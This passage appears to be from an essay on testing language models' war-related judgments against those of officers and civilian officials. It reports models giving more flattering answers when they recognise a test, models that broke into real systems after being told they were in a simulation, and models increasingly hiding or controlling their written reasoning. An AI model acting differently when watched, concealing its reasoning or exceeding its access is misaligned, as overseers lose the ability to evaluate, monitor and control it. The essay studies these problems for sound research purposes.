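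Models show a similar tendency on ordinary personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that models gave more flattering answers when researchers showed them more questions at once, apparently because a long list revealed that it was a personality test. Shuffling and rewording the questions did not remove the bias. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found the bias in nine models and substantially reduced it by making each model choose between two equally flattering statements.

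The same technique could work for questions about war. A question that makes a model choose between protecting civilians and protecting its own troops has no obvious answer, because both choices are respectable, whereas asking only whether it would protect civilians does invite one. Andrew Bell gave officer cadets this kind of choice, so researchers could put his questions to models and compare their answers with the cadets'.

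Other remedies for insincere answers work less well on models. Anonymity and list experiments work on officers because an officer has an opinion to hide and can be sure that nobody will find out. A model may have no separate private answer. The sentence about human values may have changed the model's judgment, and Chupilkin says his results don't establish deception. Which score matters then depends on how the military would use the model. The score of 20.7 would be the better guide if the model's standing instructions contained nothing about oversight or values, and 7.3 might be if every instruction included a reminder that inspectors were checking the model's respect for human life.

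*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. The second possibility is a particular concern for wargames, and it resembles Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. Researchers therefore can't correct for reactivity by assuming that a model is always more warlike than its test results suggest.

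Other evidence on how much awareness of being tested matters is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some degree, but this doesn't show that the distinction affected their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements such as "this is a test" in models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. It also reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely.

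Chupilkin's large effect need not contradict the small one that Knecht and colleagues found. Knecht and colleagues varied whether a model's reasoning mentioned a test, while Chupilkin also told the models what the test was about. If that explains the different results, researchers could avoid much of the problem by not revealing what they are measuring. But a model that never mentions a test may still have recognized one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

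Test questions about war are especially hard to disguise as real requests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that there are many dangerous tasks developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model that receives one has good reason to suspect a test. No real government has asked Claude to decide whether to invade a neighbor. An officer taking a survey also knows that the situation is invented, but the officer's everyday work provides other evidence of what he or she would do.

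### What testing models makes possible

Testing models has practical advantages over surveying officers. Hanson and Knuppe got answers from only about a fifth of the Naval War College's students, while Chupilkin obtained all 12,800 planned answers. He could also ask the same model about every combination of forecasts, with and without the extra sentence. An officer who had to rate 32 wars twenty times each would get tired, remember earlier answers and soon guess the purpose of the study.

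Collecting another thousand answers from each model, however, would not increase the sample beyond 20 models. Chupilkin properly calculated his margin of error from differences among the 20 models, rather than treating the 12,800 answers as separate respondents. More repetition would not have helped him decide between 20.7 and 7.3 either, because both figures are already precise and measure slightly different things.

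Another advantage is that researchers can record what models do, whereas hardly anyone can check the promises officers make in surveys, such as to resign over an immoral order. In a simulated campaign, researchers can save every order a model sends, along with the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write before they act. In Touchent's English games, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 games in which its reasoning used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Such records can suggest why a model acted, although Touchent notes that they can't prove the moral language caused the restraint.

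This evidence is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report for the AI Security Institute by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, according to the institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Wang, Pachocki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), and they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

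If a future model recommended a nuclear threat without writing down its reasons, researchers could still vary the facts of the crisis and infer which ones mattered, as Chupilkin did. They would have more trouble telling whether the model had recognized that it was being tested. Civilian control would also be weaker, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect shirking.

Secrecy also makes testing difficult. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 papers that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy. They explain that governments hide how they use AI, companies have commercial reasons to say little, and models change after researchers have tested them. Foreign policy questions also often have no agreed correct answer. This matters less when measuring a preference gap, which only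 requires comparing a model's choices with what civilian leaders want, whether or not those leaders are right.

### Models, officers and officials

No published study appears to have put the same questions about war to language models, serving officers and civilian officials. Lamparth and colleagues came closest, but they treated their experts as a single group and did not compare soldiers with civilians. For the nuclear benchmark, officers only checked that some of the scenarios were valid. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios as a next step.

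Other studies supply parts of the comparison. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public in nine countries had to identify a military target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. It shows that researchers can compare military and civilian samples on a question about AI, but it tested how people use a model's advice, and no model answered the questions. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that ChatGPT earned an A-minus in all three categories of a mock oral examination the college gave it in February 2026. This shows that a model can discuss strategy as well as a good student at the college, but officers who pass the same examination may still disagree about whether to fight a particular war.

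A valid measure would have to start by surveying the officials who would give an AI-run force its orders, even though experts and members of the public are easier to recruit. There are few such officials, but even a small sample could give a fairly precise average. If their scores on Chupilkin's scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 × 20/√100). The added sentence moved the models' average by more than three times that much. Researchers would therefore gain more from finding out which wording best predicts a model's conduct than from recruiting another hundred officials.

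They would also have to test the model that the military uses, with its tuning, standing instructions and access to documents. An average across 20 commercial models would not describe any force that someone would build. A new version may also behave differently, so a measurement made in January might be out of date by June.

Researchers should compare what the model and officials respond to, as well as their average willingness to fight. Suppose the model's willingness score is 35 when a war is likely to succeed and 5 when it is not, while officials score 35 when few civilians would die and 5 when many would. If researchers test all four combinations of likely success and civilian deaths equally often, both groups average 20 and there appears to be no gap. A president who saw only those averages would be unprepared for the two cases in which the groups disagree. For a war that is likely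 to succeed but would kill many civilians, the model scores 35 and officials score 5. For a war that is likely to fail but would kill few, the scores are reversed.

The answer options also need checking. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or not. Officials and officers might want the same option, and a questionnaire without it could create or hide a gap.

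Finally, researchers would have to compare a model's answers with its conduct in an exercise that it cannot easily distinguish from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a promising method that imitates the situations in which people actually use a model. For GPT-5.2, rates of test awareness in these simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in traditional alignment evaluations. A military version would need realistic records of how armed forces use AI, and most of those are classified. A defense ministry could run the test with its own records, but outsiders would then have to trust its account of how closely its force agrees with the government.
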